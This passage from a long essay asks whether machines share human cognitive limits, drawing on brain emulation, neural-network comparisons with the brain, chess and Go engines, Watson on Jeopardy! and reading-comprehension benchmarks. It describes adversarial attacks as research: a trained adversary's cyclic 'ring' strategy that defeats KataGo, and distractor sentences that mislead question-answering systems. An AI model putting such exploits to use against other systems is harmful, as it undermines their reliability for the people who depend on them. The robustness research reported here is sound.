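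In a footnote, Cannell limits his claim to tasks that were important in evolution, such as vision, and grants that the case for the brain being inefficient at multiplying large numbers is "quite strong". So by his own account, a machine doesn't need to do arithmetic the way the brain does. The different-profile view predicts that machines will have large advantages in such evolutionarily recent skills. People have the fewest limits to pass on to machines in vision, where he thinks the brain is close to optimal.

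His case is stronger as an argument about speed. A graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems) can do about as many operations as a brain, but in 2021 it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed for a brain-sized network. Holding the network therefore takes about 1,000 GPUs. Together they can run 1,000 copies at about human speed, because each connection they fetch from memory can serve many copies at once, but they can't run one copy 1,000 times faster. If early human-level systems are as large as brains, they might well think no faster than people. The copies could still share what they learned, because they all run on the same stored connections.

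### Which limits would a brain emulation keep?

Whole brain emulation is the best case for the inheritance premise because it repeats the brain's algorithm by design. Its makers would scan a brain, work out from the scan how its parts interact, and simulate them. The computing required depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Carlsmith reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study, estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons and 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracked the random behaviour of single molecules. Most people at a workshop on emulation expected the requirement to be between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

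Brain emulation is a long way off. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to Carlsmith, as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a neuron does with its inputs. By 2020 language models could already write passable paragraphs, so the lack of a realistic worm simulation is some evidence against the idea that copying the brain is the natural route to human-level AI.

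In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulations, most of which run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. At that speed, an emulation that was otherwise a perfect copy of someone would live through a subjective year in under nine hours.

| Human limit | What happens to it in the emulation |
|---|---|
| Slow thought | Disappears by the clock, though each decision takes as many mental steps as before |
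| A working memory of about four to seven chunks | Stays |
| One deliberate line of thought at a time | Stays in each copy, but many copies can work at once |
| Errors from mental shortcuts | Stay until the emulation changes its habits |
| One lifetime of experience | Grows longer, for as long as the mind can still learn |
| No copying between brains | Disappears for whole minds, but not for single memories or skills |

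The entry on shortcuts follows from resource rationality. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could take many more samples before each action in the physical world, and so make far fewer errors. But a faithful copy would start with the human habit of taking one sample. Faster hardware removes the reason for taking only one, but the errors would remain until the emulation learned to think for longer or someone edited it.

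Copying has similar limits. A hundred copies of an emulated lawyer could read a hundred files in an afternoon, but the original would not remember them all. The lawyer's knowledge is spread over trillions of synapses. After an afternoon apart, the copies' synapses would no longer match, so the copies would have to report to each other in words, as colleagues do. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that old emulations, though potentially immortal, would eventually lose their jobs to younger ones.

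Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses three categories from Bostrom. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform existing ones, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. Emulation could lead fairly directly to the first two. An unmodified emulation would never become the third, because every copy would have the same working memory and blind spots as the original.

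Some human limits come from the world instead of the brain, so a faster emulation of the brain would still have them. Sotala reviews research finding that people become experts through practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get such feedback and perform well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't and perform badly even after long experience. An emulated forecaster could study old records at great speed but would still have to wait until tomorrow to check today's forecast. Chaotic systems such as the weather also limit how far ahead anyone can predict. But Sotala points out that the existence of such limits doesn't show that people are anywhere near them.

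A system that repeats the brain's computation would therefore inherit the limits of the brain's algorithm, such as the span of working memory, but mostly not those of its hardware, such as slowness and mortality. Even in this case, which is the most favourable to the shared-limits view, the system's abilities would differ from a person's, because it would complete any task that needs only thought faster than a human could.

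### Do trained networks come to compute as brains do?

A weaker version of the shared-limits view is that machines may not have to compute as brains do, but training leads them to do so anyway because the brain's solutions are the ones that work. Researchers can test this by comparing representations, the patterns of activity that an input produces in a network or a brain. Cannell cites the well-established finding that the early layers of networks trained on natural images typically come to detect edges and simple textures, as the first visual area of the cortex does.

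Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that such convergence is general. They gave the same items to pairs of models and checked whether both models treated the same items as similar. For a captioned picture of a beach, for example, they could check whether a vision model given the pictures and a language model given the captions found the same nearest neighbours. More capable vision models agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text alone. Huh and colleagues suggest that all these models are approaching a shared statistical model of the world.

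The trend is clearer than the degree of agreement. The highest agreement score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Their experiments also mainly compared models with one another rather than with brains. Models that represent the same world will share some structure, and a brain may share it too, but these systems can still differ in how much they remember, how fast they work and which errors they make.

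Direct comparisons with brains now provide less evidence that AI systems converge on the brain's computation. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that as networks' accuracy on a standard set of photographs rose towards and beyond the human level, their predictions got worse. Recordings of which parts of an image excited the neurons showed that the networks relied on different visual features.

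Linsley and colleagues reversed the decline by also training networks to rely on the parts of an image that people find important. The networks then predicted the neurons' responses better without losing accuracy. So a brain-like solution could perform equally well, but ordinary training did not produce it. This is a problem for both the necessity premise and the fallback, because developers can choose whether a network processes images as people do.

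Later work has refined this result, but it doesn't support the idea that networks keep getting closer to the brain as their performance improves. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, compared more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their behaviour kept becoming more human-like, but their match to neural activity levelled off. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that similarity to primate vision has stopped rising with accuracy and in some tests has fallen. The two studies disagree about behaviour, and the answer may depend on which networks and images researchers choose.

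People spend longer reading words they did not expect. Researchers can measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model gave that word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. If the model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, surprisal should predict how long the reader spends on each word.

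In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested 13 models from two families. Within each family, the better a model was at predicting text, the worse it was at predicting reading times. The larger models erred most noticeably on names, which people read more slowly than the models predicted. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorise word sequences from their training data, and so assign high probability to names that human readers find surprising. On this account, the mismatch arises because the models lack a human limit, poor memory for text.

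Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) partly correct this picture in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and earlier studies had used only the last layer's predictions. When they extracted predictions from intermediate layers, large models matched human reading times and brain responses as well as small models did, or better. Large models may therefore form human-like expectations partway through and then improve on them in later layers. If so, a system can share a good part of human processing and still make final predictions that no human reader could.

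## What do chess and Go engines show?

Chess was one of the first intellectual tasks at which machines overtook the best people, and decades of recorded games show how it happened. Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, point out that chess gives researchers an objective measure of performance, which most goals in AI lack. The games also show how each side loses, which matters more here because a machine with human limits should lose in the same ways people do.

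### How people and engines choose a move

A player has over 30 legal moves in an average chess position, and the opponent has about as many replies to each. To choose well, a player has to search (work out what could follow each move) and evaluate (judge how good the resulting positions are).

A grandmaster searches very few positions. Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) puts the human rate at two positions a second, while *Will our human intuition be a match for true artificial intelligence?*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives a maximum of three to five. Human players rely more on recognising what matters. In an experiment CSIRO describes, players looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Experts did much better than novices, but their advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. So the experts probably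 had no more short-term memory than the novices but remembered the pieces in larger chunks.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 special chips. Programmers and grandmasters had written its evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by adding up points for material, king safety, control of the centre and so on. The program worked back from the scores at the end of each line of play to the current position, on the assumption that each side would always choose the move with the best score for itself.

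Chess programmers call one move by one side a ply. With 30 possible moves at each ply, there are 30⁸, or about 660 billion, ways to play the next eight plies, and Deep Blue would have needed 55 minutes to check them all. But once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case, this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, leaves about 2 × 30⁴, or 1.6 million, ways to check, which Deep Blue could do in under a hundredth of a second.

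AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), uses a neural network instead of a hand-written formula. The network learned entirely from games that AlphaZero played against itself. Given a position, it estimates the likely result and assigns each legal move a probability of being worth trying. The search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

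Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, a move with P = 0.3 that the search has tried 9 times gets a bonus of 0.3. An untried move with P = 0.001 gets only 0.01, so the search may not look at it for a long time. The network's first impression largely decides what the search examines, much as a grandmaster's does.

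Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, had a hand-written evaluation function in 2017. Since 2020 it has used a neural network for evaluation, while still searching with the older alpha-beta method. The network is small enough to evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer.

| Player | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes | Source of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
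| Grandmaster | 2–5 | 360–900 | Experience of familiar patterns |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 200 million | 36 billion | Hand-written formula |
| Stockfish (2017) | 70 million | 12.6 billion | Hand-written formula |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 80,000 | 14.4 million | Large neural network, trained by self-play |
| Current Stockfish | Millions, depending on the computer | Hundreds of millions or more | Small neural network |

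AlphaZero beat the 2017 version of Stockfish while examining about 1/875 as many positions, though it did much more arithmetic on each one. It still examined at least 16,000 times as many positions as a person does. Ford and Hayes thought the differences between Deep Blue and Kasparov were "more quantitative than qualitative", since both looked ahead and evaluated the positions they reached. In those terms, AlphaZero is closer to Kasparov than Deep Blue was, but no player in the table got its strength by copying the human method in detail.

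Some people did try to copy the human method. In 1994 the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik said that his laboratory's program would consider only 20 or 30 positions, as a master does, and that he hoped to have it ready in a few months (reprinted in Müller and Schaeffer, *Man Versus Machine*, 2018). None of the engines that overtook people came from this project. CSIRO mentions a later program, CHUMP, that looks for patterns instead of searching many combinations, and says that such programs play mediocre chess. These failures don't prove that the human method cannot work in a machine, but they do show that it was not the easiest route to strong play, which is a problem for the view that a machine has to use it.

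### What the early engines got wrong

By the early 1990s grandmasters were studying engines' games for weaknesses. According to Müller and Schaeffer, the grandmasters found that the engines calculated better than people, never tired, and did not rule out moves for looking odd, but had several failings that a strong human player would not have had.

| Weakness of engines in the early 1990s | Reason |
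|---|---|
| Closed positions, where pawns block the board | The right plan took more moves than the search covered |
| Trapped pieces | The formula gave full value to a piece that could never move again |
| Giving up material for a lasting advantage | The formula rarely let any other advantage outweigh a pawn |
| Many endgames | People knew the patterns, but the result was too many moves away |
| Quiet positions | The engine made aggressive moves that weakened its own side |

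Most of these come from the search horizon, the depth at which a program stops looking. A program that searches eight plies will not make a blunder that its opponent can exploit within four moves, but beyond that depth it relies only on its evaluation formula.

David Bronstein, who had once played for the world championship, lost to the engine Hitech in 1990 and then worked out how to exploit flaws in its evaluation. He would give up a pawn, which made the engine's evaluation of its own position too high, and attack the king. In their 1993 game, Hitech captured a pawn with a rook that could never get out again. Material looked level, but Hitech lost ten moves later. Bronstein scored a total of 11½ points out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 Aegon tournaments, where people played only against computers.

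Chess engines improved anyway. At the Harvard Cup, programs playing grandmasters at a fast time limit scored 16% in 1989 and 35% in 1995. Deep Blue's designers wrote evaluation terms for every computer weakness they knew of. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games against the program Deep Fritz by playing cautiously for advantages too far ahead for it to calculate, but the match ended 4–4. He lost a second match in 2006. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he writes that by about 2010 people had no chance against engines.

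A 2016 CSIRO article gives a position meant to show that engines still could not handle blocked pawns. White wins by walking the king around the pawns. According to the article, finding this plan takes a search of 20 plies, and the first 15 alone contain about 10 trillion positions. A reader replied with a log in which an engine reached 15 plies after examining fewer than 24,000 positions, because it could skip the rest. At 18 plies, after 0.047 seconds, its estimate of White's advantage jumped from 2.7 pawns to 4.5. This is only one log from an unnamed engine, but it suggests that a good search can skip more positions than the article implied.

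Later engines also began to sacrifice material. In one published win against Stockfish, AlphaZero gave up a pawn on the seventh move for an advantage that mattered only much later in the game. Some positions may still mislead modern engines, but people can no longer reach them often enough to win.

Human players still had weaknesses that engines lacked. In the second game of the 2006 match, Kramnik overlooked Deep Fritz's threat of checkmate on the next move. Any engine that searches two plies avoids this mistake. Ford and Hayes list limited short-term memory, distraction and emotion among the human weaknesses that there is no reason to build into a chess program, and at least one of these probably contributed to Kramnik's mistake.

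### Was Fritz valuable because it made mistakes?

In a comment on lukeprog's post, Logos01 used chess to argue that AGIs would not be flawless calculators. He wrote that Fritz was the "inheritor" of Deep Blue, that it had initially lost to Kasparov, and that it was the superior AI because it could be unclear, forget and make mistakes.

Frans Morsch developed Fritz from his own earlier program, and the German company ChessBase released it in 1991. Fritz beat an early version of Deep Blue at the 1995 computer world championship. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the second in 1997. A version of Fritz drew a four-game match with Kasparov in 2003.

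When Kramnik prepared for Deep Fritz, he ran Fritz on a laptop through the games of Deep Blue's 1997 match. Where a move depended on deep calculation, Fritz chose the same one as Deep Blue nine times out of ten. Where it depended on judging the position, Fritz usually did slightly better. A more careful evaluation had therefore made up for far slower hardware. This supports part of what Logos01 had in mind, that raw calculation isn't everything, but the improvement came from making fewer errors, so Fritz's mistakes weren't the source of its strength either.

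The chess program Fritz could make mistakes on purpose. A 1998 version had a "Friend" mode that adjusted its strength to the opponent during a game, and a later version let customers choose the rating at which it played. ChessBase added these weaknesses because people enjoy a game they can win. Like the deliberate arithmetic errors of Turing's machine, they were unrelated to how the program calculated.

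### How long did it take to pass the best players?

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A player with a 100-point lead should score 64% on average. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

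According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. AI Impacts counts from a 1957 program rated around 800, although it could not find the original source for that rating. The period ends in 2006, when the engine Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human 2851. AI Impacts does not count Deep Blue's 1997 victory, because winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall. Kramnik also believes Kasparov was still the better player that year.

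Chess programs on home computers crossed the upper part of the human range faster. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish list of the best programs for personal computers. The leading program in 1984 had a rating of 1631, a little above that of an average player. By 2005, 21 years later, the leading program was stronger than any human.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, recalled in an interview that people kept predicting that chess engines' progress would tail off, first at a rating of around 2200, then at 2400, then at 2500. If engines had shared the limits that hold human players below 2900, progress should have slowed sharply near that level at the latest. By July 2020 the top engine was rated 3558, which predicts a score of 98% against Carlsen at his best. That prediction is rough, since engines now earn their ratings mainly by playing each other.

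Other tasks took different amounts of time. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that Go programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, while image classifiers took only 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. These estimates measure the progress of a whole field of research. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in less than a day of training, because its designers could build on earlier work and run a very large number of practice games.

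### What AlphaZero shares with human players

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so any knowledge it shares with people must come from the game itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) looked for such knowledge with a method called probing. Researchers choose a human concept, such as which side has more material, and record the network's internal activity on many positions. They fit a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activity, and test it on new positions. If the formula predicts well, the network's activity carries that information.

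Probes could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activations. The concepts became predictable at around the stage of training when its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Probing alone cannot show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Even so, this is one of the better pieces of evidence for convergence. Material and king safety matter for winning at chess, whether the player is a human or a machine.

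AlphaZero also had knowledge that people lacked. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in its games that do not appear in human games. The researchers searched the network's activity for new concepts and collected positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters then studied these positions to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

Four players are a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from general practice. But if top players can learn a concept from examples, limited working memory had not kept them from finding it. They had probably missed it because no one can play enough games to discover everything useful, or because human teaching had emphasized other ideas. The study also suggests that AlphaZero and people have different goals. AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming that both sides play perfectly, whereas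 people also consider the mistakes an opponent is likely to make.

### A blind spot in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, the adversary, that was trained only to defeat KataGo and succeeded. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

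The adversary wins with a strategy called the cyclic attack. It lets KataGo surround some of the adversary's stones with a ring-shaped chain, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. A person who knows the rules can see the problem by counting the empty points beside the ring.

More search did not reliably fix this weakness. The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo made 10 million visits per move (a visit is one step of the search to a position). At the 16,000 positions a second that AlphaZero searched in Go, 10 million visits would take over ten minutes. A likely reason is that the network guides the search. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that would save the group. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without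 a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman engines. The weakness therefore seems to come from something the engines' training has in common.

KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an earlier adversary, adapted to the strengthened engine, built a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of its games, even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. The original attack won more often against the undefended engine, so the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Still, amateurs can beat this adversary, so a superhuman player should not lose half its games to it.

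People have blind spots too. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) cites research on "invisible moves", good moves that chess players overlook because of their habits, such as moves near the edge of the board. But a professional who lost to a ring would look out for rings in the next game, much as Bronstein changed his approach after losing to Hitech. KataGo's network stays the same until its developers retrain it, and even then what it learned did not generalize. This is strong evidence for the different-profile view.

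### Why some programs keep human errors

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program designed to predict the moves people will play. Its neural network is based on AlphaZero's but was trained on human games from the website Lichess, and its developers can adjust it to players of a particular strength. Maia predicts those players' moves, including bad ones, much more accurately than ordinary engines do. The comparison included an open-source version of AlphaZero, so the difference comes mainly from what the network learned to do. Maia also chooses moves without searching ahead, which helps keep its play human.

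*Modeling the Centaur* reports that Maia matches over half of human moves. To test whether Maia also shared human biases, the study used games in which either Maia or Leela, a much stronger engine of AlphaZero's type, was picked at random to make each move. Maia favoured captures and checks, as people do, and was less likely than Leela to move near the edge of the board. But it was no less likely than Leela to move pieces backwards, although people often miss such moves. Copying human choices therefore reproduced most, but not all, of the biases the study examined.

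Maia makes many of the mistakes people make, but it has no model of human thinking. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) lists this as a difference from its own method and reports 25% better predictions. A program can evidently make many of a person's mistakes without having the limits that caused them, so human-like errors in a machine are weak evidence that it shares the brain's computation.

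Learning from people doesn't always preserve their errors, either. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the records. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling. A model trained to imitate gives each move i a probability pᵢ. Before choosing, it can change the probabilities to

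pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model chooses moves as often as the players did. As T falls, it chooses the most common move more and more often.

In one hypothetical position, 60% of players find the right move and 20% make each of two mistakes. In another, 40% find the right move and 60% make the same mistake.

| Temperature | Right move, if the mistakes differ | Right move, if most players make the same mistake |
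|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 12% |

Lowering the temperature acts like a vote. It removes mistakes that vary from person to person, including those that, according to resource rationality, come from consulting only one sample, but it makes widely shared mistakes more frequent. A program that imitates people can therefore become better than any of them while keeping, or even exaggerating, their shared misconceptions. AlphaZero could avoid both kinds of human mistake because it learned from the results of games, not from anyone's opinion of the right move.

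### People and engines in one team

If people and engines have different weaknesses, a team of both might beat either alone. Ford and Hayes describe the 1997 match as one between Kasparov and a person who used Deep Blue to choose the moves, and they remark on how well that person did for someone who knew so little chess. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and engines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters.

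A team made up of a person and an engine needs to know whose advice to follow. Suppose that in 1,000 positions the engine finds the best move 990 times and the person 600 times, and that the person is right in 5 of the 10 cases where the engine is wrong. The team would find 995 best moves if it always knew whom to trust, but only 795 on average if it chose at random. The person can therefore raise the team's score by at most half a percentage point, and can easily lower it by much more. When engines still misjudged closed positions, a grandmaster knew when to overrule them, but people had less to add as those recognisable failings disappeared.

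People have gained more by learning from engines between games. Kramnik recalls that in the 1990s grandmasters mostly used engines to check their analysis for blunders, and that even Kasparov's analysis contained some. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of play rose after personal computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s, and again after neural-network engines arrived. Other changes may have contributed, but the timing fits Kramnik's account. People had therefore missed some things in chess because their experience was limited, and better examples could reduce that limit. Their search speed of a few positions a second has not changed in the same way.

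### From one game to a general mind

Chess and Go engines confirm that the necessity premise is false for single tasks, but its defenders can still argue that it holds for general systems. A general mind may have to resemble a human one because it needs skills that are useless in chess, such as holding a conversation.

AlphaZero weakens this reply a little. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to be both general and strong, because one design mastered chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess, and conventional chess and shogi programs had needed a lot of game-specific knowledge. But AlphaZero had to train a separate network for each game. All three games also have fixed rules, full information and a clear result, and a program can easily practise them millions of times.

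Few tasks in a person's life can be repeated many times with a clear result each time, as chess and Go can. Someone choosing a career or calming a frightened child gets one attempt and may never find out whether another choice would have been better. Machines might need more human-like methods for such tasks, but chess and Go results can't settle whether they do, or whether a general system would have the engines' abilities.

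## What do question-answering systems show?

Quiz questions are closer to everyday thinking than chess is, because they use ordinary language and can be about anything. In the 2011 exchange, faul_sname listed *Jeopardy!* among the tasks at which specialised programs already beat people. IBM's Watson had beaten two of the show's champions in a televised match earlier that year.

### How Watson turned a clue into an answer

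On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. A right answer earns the clue's value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so contestants who are unsure may do better to stay silent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the question-answering system Watson decided what to answer and whether to buzz. Watson had no internet access during a game and used a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works.

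One example is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson first analysed the grammar and looked for a word that gave the type of answer, such as "country" or "maneuver". The only such word in this clue is "he". In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's team found 2,500 different answer types, and about 12% of the clues named no type.

Watson next generated candidate answers by running many searches and extracting several hundred possibilities from the results. It kept many bad candidates because it could not recover a right answer that it missed at this stage. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Watson then ran a quick check on each candidate, such as whether it was the right type of thing, and cut the number to about 100.

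Watson then gathered evidence for each remaining candidate by searching again with the candidate added to the clue. More than 50 scoring programs judged the results. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Programs that counted shared words scored Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher, because the correct answer was the person pardoned. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, in favour of Cervantes.

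Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores to estimate the probability that its best answer was right. It had learned from old questions with known answers how much weight to give each score. If the estimate was above a threshold, Watson buzzed.

Watson answered quiz questions by checking a hundred candidates against a library, which people don't do. On a single processor this method took two hours per clue, so IBM had to spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores to get an answer in 3 to 5 seconds. Watson is therefore another counterexample to the necessity premise for single tasks, and its task covered far more subject matter than a chess engine's.

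### How much of the victory was the buzzer?

Ferrucci and colleagues measured precision, the share of attempted questions that a player gets right. A player with good confidence estimates can raise its precision by attempting only the questions it is most confident about.

| Player | Clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system, on its surest answers | 5% | 47% |
| IBM's earlier system, on everything | 100% | 13% |
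| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | About 85% |
| Typical *Jeopardy!* winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, in his 74 straight wins of 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The human and machine figures are not quite comparable, because the human figures count only the clues on which the winner beat two rivals to the buzzer, while Watson's count every clue it would have attempted with no rivals. Jennings must have known the answers to more than 62% of the clues, so he was probably still better at answering than Watson in 2010. By then Watson was winning 64% of its practice games against former contestants, whereas three equal players would each win a third.

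According to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, the match took place on January 14, 2011. It aired a month later. Over two games, Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000, and Brad Rutter, the other champion, $21,600.

The buzzer rules helped Watson. As Ferrucci and colleagues explain, contestants can buzz only once a light comes on after the host finishes reading, and anyone who presses early has to wait half a second. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on and could press the button in about a hundredth of a second. A person takes around a fifth of a second to react to a light, so Jennings and Rutter could buzz first only by guessing when it would come on.

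A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Two players each want to answer 70% of the clues, and whether one knows a clue is independent of whether the other does. They both want to answer the same 49% of the clues, and each has another 21% that only they want to answer. If each wins half the races, each answers about 45% of the clues. If one wins every race, that player answers 70% and the other 21%, so the totals of players who know the same amount can differ threefold. The real totals differed by about that ratio, although bets and the third player also affected them.

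In the last round of each game, contestants write down their answers instead of buzzing in. Jennings and Rutter were both right each time, and Watson was right once. Two clues are too few to rank anyone, but together with the precision figures they suggest that Watson answered about as well as a champion and that most of its winning margin came from the buzzer. The buzzer advantage also fits the different-profile view, since Watson was not limited by human reaction time.

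### Why a champion would not have said Toronto

Watson's wrong answer in the last round of the first game became the best-known moment of the match. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another named after a battle. Watson wrote Toronto, while both champions wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway.

A champion who couldn't think of the airports might still have guessed an American city, such as New York, because a person treats the category as a condition that every answer must meet. Watson treated it as one piece of evidence among many, because *Jeopardy!* categories are often puns, and Ferrucci and colleagues note that some are useless or even misleading for a computer. The clue was also among the minority that named no type of answer, since it referred to the city only as "its". With little else to go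 on, weak evidence for Toronto could outweigh its mismatch with the category, which would have ruled it out for any human contestant.

Watson's confidence in the answer was low, and it would not have answered an ordinary clue with so little confidence, but the last round requires every contestant to answer. Its confidence threshold normally hid mistakes like this one, so its record on the show probably made its errors look more human than they were.

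### Reading tests and the distracting sentence

A reading-comprehension test gives a system the text that contains the answer, so it depends much less on stored knowledge. The best-known test of the late 2010s was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, whose questions are about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Its main score, F1, measures the overlap between the system's words and a reference answer. If P is the share of the system's words that are in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that the system gave, then

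F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A system that answers "quarterback John Elway" when the reference is "John Elway" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.8.

In 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score for exact matches in January 2018, and Google's BERT passed the human F1 score later that year. The human figure is low partly because two careful readers can choose slightly different words from the same sentence as the answer, so a system could pass it without reading better than people do.

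*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had already shown how fragile such scores were. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a leading system correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then ended the paragraph it was reading with a new sentence about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

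To produce these sentences, a program changed key words in the question so that its meaning was different, invented a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. People then corrected the grammar. The statement never contradicted the true answer. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the method cut the average F1 score of 16 systems from 75% to 36%. The 36% figure uses the most damaging of several sentences for each question. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence at random, people's scores fell by only about three points. The systems had apparently learned to look for a sentence that resembled the question, which works in most Wikipedia paragraphs but is not how people read.

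The 16 systems were older than those that passed the human score, but *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) still described strong SQuAD systems as vulnerable to added sentences. The second version of the test, SQuAD 2.0, included questions that the paragraph didn't answer, so systems also had to recognise when to decline. Systems passed the human score on that version in 2019.

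Newer models handle many of the old tricks, though the evidence comes from a different game, quizbowl. A moderator reads clues that go from hard to easy, and players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) report in *GRACE* that, on questions written in 2019 to fool machines, GPT-4 reached 80% accuracy after only 60% of the clues. They then had expert writers compose 243 new questions while watching where GPT-3.5 went wrong. On these, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right less than half the time until they had at least 90% of the clues. As with KataGo, fixing the known weaknesses had left others for people to find. Carroll (2026), writing for the University of Maryland in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, reports that by May 2026 computers were catching up on such questions too.

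### One skill model for people and machines

A single accuracy score can't show whether two players find the same questions hard. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) examined this for people and AI systems, using more than 300,000 quizbowl responses from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. The researchers turned each question into several test items, the first with one clue, the next with two, and so on, which produced 3,042 items. Few people had answered many questions, so the researchers also grouped people of similar skill into teams of 5, 10 and 15 that decided by majority vote.

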